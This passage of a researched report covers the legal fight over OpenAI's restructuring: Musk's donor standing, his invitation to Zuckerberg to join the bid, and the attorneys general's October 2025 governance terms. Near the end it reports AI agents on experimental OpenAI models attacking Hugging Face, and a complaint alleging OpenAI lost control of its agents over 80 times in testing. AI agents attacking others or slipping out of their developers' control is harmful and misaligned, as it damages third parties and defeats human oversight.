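OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had given the money through intermediaries, mainly donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund can take the tax deduction at once and recommend later which charity should receive the money, but the fund owns it in the meantime. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in the money.

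OpenAI relied on a case in which the Ninth Circuit rejected a donor's lawsuit against his own fund over its fees. Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk's case was different because he was suing the charity that received the money for allegedly breaking the conditions of the gift. Many people now give through these funds, and she thought OpenAI's rule would make a large number of charitable trusts harder to enforce.

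Finally, OpenAI argued that a California statute on lawsuits over charitable assets did not apply to it because it was a Delaware corporation. The judge disagreed because OpenAI's headquarters, assets and main activities were in California.

None of this made Musk the representative of Californians that Meta had described. In private notes from November 2017, which the judge quoted, Brockman wrote that it would "be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning Musk, and "to convert to a b-corp [roughly a PBC] without him". The notes are good evidence for Musk's complaint that his co-founders had deceived him. But they have little bearing on what the public was owed, because converting OpenAI with Musk's agreement would have taken just as much from the charity.

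Musk's lawsuit could still have helped the public if he had won. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* lets donors sue partly because their suits improve the enforcement of charitable trusts in general.

### Musk, Zuckerberg and the bid

Seven weeks after Meta's letter, Musk asked Zuckerberg about joining a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property (IP). Rogelberg (2026), in *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match*, describes their text messages, which became public in court filings in March 2026. On February 3, 2025, Zuckerberg praised the progress of the federal cost-cutting effort Musk was leading and offered his help. Musk replied by asking whether he was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others". Zuckerberg offered to discuss it "live", and Musk said he would call the next day.

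Musk and his fellow bidders made their offer a week later. OpenAI itself told the court that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta had signed the letter of intent or taken part in the bid, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Tried to Enlist Zuckerberg to Help Finance OpenAI Bid* (2025).

OpenAI subpoenaed Meta on June 18, 2025, for documents about any bid for OpenAI or its assets, including Meta's discussions with other bidders. Meta objected on July 2. A week later, Quartz reports, the court ruled that evidence about Musk's bid was relevant to the case because the bid might be inconsistent with his theories of liability.

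OpenAI discussed its request with Meta four times, then asked the judge in August to order Meta to produce the documents. By then Musk had disclosed under oath that he had talked to Zuckerberg about financing the bid, CTV News reported.

Meta called the request "overly burdensome". It argued that its documents could contain no evidence of "coordination" because it had not joined the bid, and that OpenAI should get the bidders' messages from the bidders, according to Fortune (2025). The argument about the bidders' messages was reasonable, but the one about coordination was weak, because two companies can discuss a bid, or agree on how to treat a competitor, without both signing an offer. The text messages later confirmed that Musk and Zuckerberg had at least arranged to talk.

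These messages do not show that Musk had anything to do with Meta's letter to Bonta, which Meta had sent seven weeks earlier. Musk and Zuckerberg also exchanged other messages. When Musk's lawyers tried to keep the exchanges out of the trial, they said that some discussed "Musk's political activity and this lawsuit". The two men had therefore talked about the case, but that description does not show what they said or whether they planned anything together. The lawyers called the messages recent and irrelevant, and accused OpenAI of using them to turn people against Musk.

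The invitation to Zuckerberg gives some support to Noble's suspicion that Musk wanted the assets for himself. Musk was asking the head of a competing AI company to join him in buying OpenAI's technology, and the texts as reported do not mention OpenAI's charitable mission. If Zuckerberg had accepted, Meta would have been bidding for the same assets it had accused OpenAI of taking for private gain.

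### OpenAI asks for an investigation of Musk

On April 6, 2026, about three weeks before the trial, OpenAI itself asked attorneys general Bonta and Jennings to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports. Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, accused Musk of trying repeatedly "to wrest control of the nonprofit for his personal gain". He gave as an example the $97.4 billion bid, which OpenAI had called a sham a year earlier.

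Russell reports in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial* that Kwon also accused Musk and Zuckerberg of colluding against OpenAI. Kwon cited a *New Yorker* article, published the same day, which reported that Musk had hired investigators to collect damaging information about Altman. He also complained that Musk was using his lawsuit to interfere with the agreements OpenAI had reached with the two attorneys general in October 2025. That gave Bonta and Jennings their own reason to care about the outcome of the trial.

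The messages between Musk and Zuckerberg that were public by then are weak evidence of collusion, since they show Musk inviting Zuckerberg to join a bid and Zuckerberg did not join. Much of the rest of Kwon's complaint concerned Musk's lawsuit. American antitrust law generally protects people who go to court or write to an official, even if they hope to hurt a competitor, unless the lawsuit or request is a sham. The same rule would protect Meta's and OpenAI's letters to Bonta.

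Bonta's office said it was reviewing Kwon's letter and declined to comment further. Coverage of the letter includes no response from Jennings. In November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, a separate matter described in the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

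## What did the attorneys general obtain from OpenAI, and how did that affect Musk's case?

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring on October 9, 2024, seven weeks before Musk's lawyers asked for an injunction. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reports that she told Judge Gonzalez Rogers about the review in an amicus brief that December. The judge accepted the brief, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

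Musk's lawyers welcomed the investigation but told the judge that Delaware had come too late and had already failed as a regulator. They added that the state could not protect the plaintiffs' interests, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). The complaint about timing was partly right. Delaware had had five years to question OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, which dated from 2019, but Jennings began reviewing the 2024 plan before OpenAI published it. The lawyers were right that a state representing the public would not necessarily protect the plaintiffs, one of which was xAI.

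### The petition and the open letter

On April 9, 2025, a group of California nonprofits, foundations and labor organizations petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring. They also wanted the nonprofit's assets properly valued and transferred to charities "fully independent of OpenAI", according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

Two weeks later, more than 30 people published an open letter to Bonta and Jennings called "Not For Private Gain". Hinton, Russell, Lessig and Encode's Nathan Calvin signed it, as did five of the twelve former employees who were waiting to hear whether Gonzalez Rogers would read their brief. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, points out that the petitioners had focused on whether the nonprofit would get a fair price, while the letter's signers asked whether it should give up control at all.

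In Not For Private Gain (2025), the signers asked the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control, make OpenAI explain itself, and remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision. Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that OpenAI's structure kept it focused on its mission, and the signers wanted to know what had changed by September 2024.

The signers objected to OpenAI's stated plan for the nonprofit to fund health care, education and science, which are good causes but do little to make AGI safe. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work.

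They wanted "parties with a special interest" to be able to enforce OpenAI's duties, alongside the attorneys general and directors, but they did not ask either official to support Musk. California's supreme court used the quoted phrase in *Holt*, one of the cases behind Gonzalez Rogers's later ruling that Musk could sue.

### OpenAI changes its plan

On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all. Its lawyers told Bonta that the board decided this after deliberating, consulting civic leaders and engaging with both attorneys general. Jennings later said that OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. In October, Bonta said that his office had investigated both plans and won concessions in "extensive negotiations", according to the California Attorney General's Office, but he did not specifically claim to have caused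 the reversal.

OpenAI may also have wanted protection from Musk's takeover bid. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering new powers for the nonprofit's board to fend off the bid. A board that alone appoints a company's directors can better resist a hostile buyer.

OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition on May 15, saying it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Their statement had been accurate only since May 5. The petition, written in April, addressed the 2024 plan, under which the PBC would "run and control" the business.

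The lawyers gave a more substantial answer about the 2019 asset transfer, which Meta had also questioned. They said the nonprofit had received an equity stake worth the assets' fair market value, based on an independent valuation that its board had requested. If that valuation was sound, it answers much of the complaint that investors got charitable assets too cheaply, but the letter gives no figures from the valuation.

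The lawyers also quoted the former employees' proposed brief to show that the 2019 structure protected the mission. Gonzalez Rogers had refused to consider that brief two weeks earlier. The former employees had praised the structure because they thought OpenAI was about to abandon it.

On May 12, Not For Private Gain followed up its open letter with a second one, which objected that under the new plan the PBC's directors would have no duty to put the mission first unless the company wrote one into its certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. Three days later, OpenAI's lawyers confirmed that the directors would have to "balance" the mission against the interests of shareholders and other people the company affected.

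### The terms of October 2025

Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on October 28, 2025, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization the same day. California's terms largely match Delaware's and are in a written agreement with OpenAI, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Both states agreed, on conditions, not to object to the recapitalization, but neither formally approved it.

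The nonprofit holds a special class of shares in the PBC. As long as it keeps them, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors and can also remove them. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets. OpenAI had already described most of this to Bonta in May.

Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain worried that investors could use this power against directors who cared too much about the mission. That would be difficult at present because the nonprofit owns about 26% of the shares. If the vote counts all shares and the nonprofit opposes a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it. But the nonprofit's percentage could fall as OpenAI issues more shares.

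On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is in the PBC's certificate, as the follow-up letter had said it would need to be. It answers much of Encode's argument that a PBC's directors could choose profit over caution without breaching their duties. It is also the clearest sign that the attorneys general won something after May, when OpenAI was still describing a balance between the mission and shareholders' interests.

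The rule does not cover the rest of the business, where the directors can still take profit into account. Releasing a dangerous model is plainly a safety issue, but lobbying against a safety law might not be.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to make a model safer or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon machine learning professor Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. He can attend the PBC's board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. Some of the committee's powers come from a September 2024 board document that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain asked for it in November 2025.

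A weakness of the arrangement is that, in October 2025, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the PBC's, so the same people were supervising themselves. The states required a second nonprofit-only director within a year and annual training for directors on both boards, which can remind them which duty applies but doesn't remove the conflict.

The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a significant reduction in its own rights. The state can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. It can't veto the change under this provision, but three weeks is long enough to go to court. Bonta also won the same notice of any plan to move OpenAI's headquarters out of California, which has more to do with jobs and tax revenue than with OpenAI's mission.

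California's agreement gives no figure for the nonprofit's stake. It relies on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings had hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal. Not For Private Gain puts the stake at about $130 billion, compared with a reported $30 billion under discussion in January 2025. The nonprofit also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

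In return, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above the old caps. Whether that was a good trade depends on how likely OpenAI is to make enormous profits and on how many shares the warrant covers, a number OpenAI has not disclosed. The warrant also gives the nonprofit a financial reason to want rapid growth, while its committee decides when to slow down.

California can take disputes over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The state waived none of its rights, and its promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given it accurate and complete information. California and Delaware can both still sue the nonprofit's directors for neglecting their duties, including by failing to use their powers over the PBC.

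Not For Private Gain thought the states had less authority than they had before 2025, when the nonprofit controlled the whole business, but that they might use it more. Senior PBC executives must now be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and the PBC must report publicly on its mission every year.

| Request in the open letter | 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
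| Nonprofit keeps control | No | Yes, mainly through appointments and safety approvals |
| Mission comes before profit | No | On safety and security only |
| Capped profits, with the excess for the public | Not mentioned | No, but a larger stake and a warrant |
| Promise to stop competing with a safer project | Not mentioned | PBC adopts the charter, but the promise is not in its certificate |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Not mentioned | No, apart from its powers over safety and directors |

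Not For Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on the 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had taken a harsher view before the deal. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023 despite the nonprofit's formal control, which implies that preserving that control would not be enough.

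Supporters of the deal thought a PBC could serve the mission. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, called the PBC "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies with goals beyond profit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). He was talking about PBCs in general, but OpenAI's safety rule goes further than an ordinary PBC's duties, so that rule matters more here than the corporate form.

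Musk got much less than the letter's signers. The agreements left Altman and Brockman in place and allowed the business to become a PBC.

### What the agreements did to the lawsuit

The day after the recapitalization, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). "Hastily" seems inaccurate, since Jennings's review had taken more than a year. But Toberoff was right that the agreements did not settle Musk's claims.

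Under a clause headed "No impact on any other case", California's agreement applies only to the state and OpenAI and leaves their rights in other lawsuits unchanged. Musk did not sign the agreement, and its terms do not address whether his gifts created a trust. If the gifts did create one, a promise by Bonta not to object could not by itself excuse a breach of that trust.

The agreements weakened the part of Musk's case that concerned the future. He had asked for an injunction when OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI was no longer going to do that. The agreements didn't affect his complaints about the past, such as the 2023 Microsoft deal and the equity stakes for insiders.

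Part of OpenAI's defence at trial was that the recapitalization had followed a legal procedure approved by California's attorney general, according to The Next Web's *Jury deliberations to begin in OpenAI nonprofit trial*. "Approved" overstates the attorney general's agreement not to object. The states' review was useful evidence that OpenAI had not simply ignored its regulators in 2025, but much weaker evidence about what Altman and Brockman had promised Musk years earlier.

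Gonzalez Rogers resisted Musk's plan to give any damages to the nonprofit. About two weeks before closing arguments, she told his lawyers that the case depended on Musk claiming damages, so they could either drop it or proceed on the understanding that he would receive the money, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. She rebuked his lawyer Steven Molo when he told the jury in his closing argument that "we are not asking for money".

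Published coverage shows no ruling by Gonzalez Rogers on how the agreements affected Musk's claims. She did not need to decide that after accepting the jury's finding that he had sued too late. If he had won, she would have had to decide whether to undo a structure that two attorneys general had negotiated. Their agreements would not have prevented her from undoing it, but OpenAI could have cited them as a reason to keep it.

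### What the states have done since

OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, meeting the deadline for a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the first year under the agreements, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards.

California's agreement does not require the nonprofit to staff and fund its safety committee properly, although the same assessment also claims that it does. The agreement does require the PBC to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, so the nonprofit's directors could ask for more help.

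The states' main actions since then have followed a cyberattack. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. Bonta's office opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware has also served a subpoena.

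In November, Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the PBC. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which it could also use against a company with no charitable parent.

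The allegations are still relevant to the 2025 agreement, because the nonprofit's safety committee oversees OpenAI's development of models as well as their release. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to give his office timely information about its operations. But as of early December 2026, published coverage does not show either state going to court to enforce the October 2025 terms themselves.
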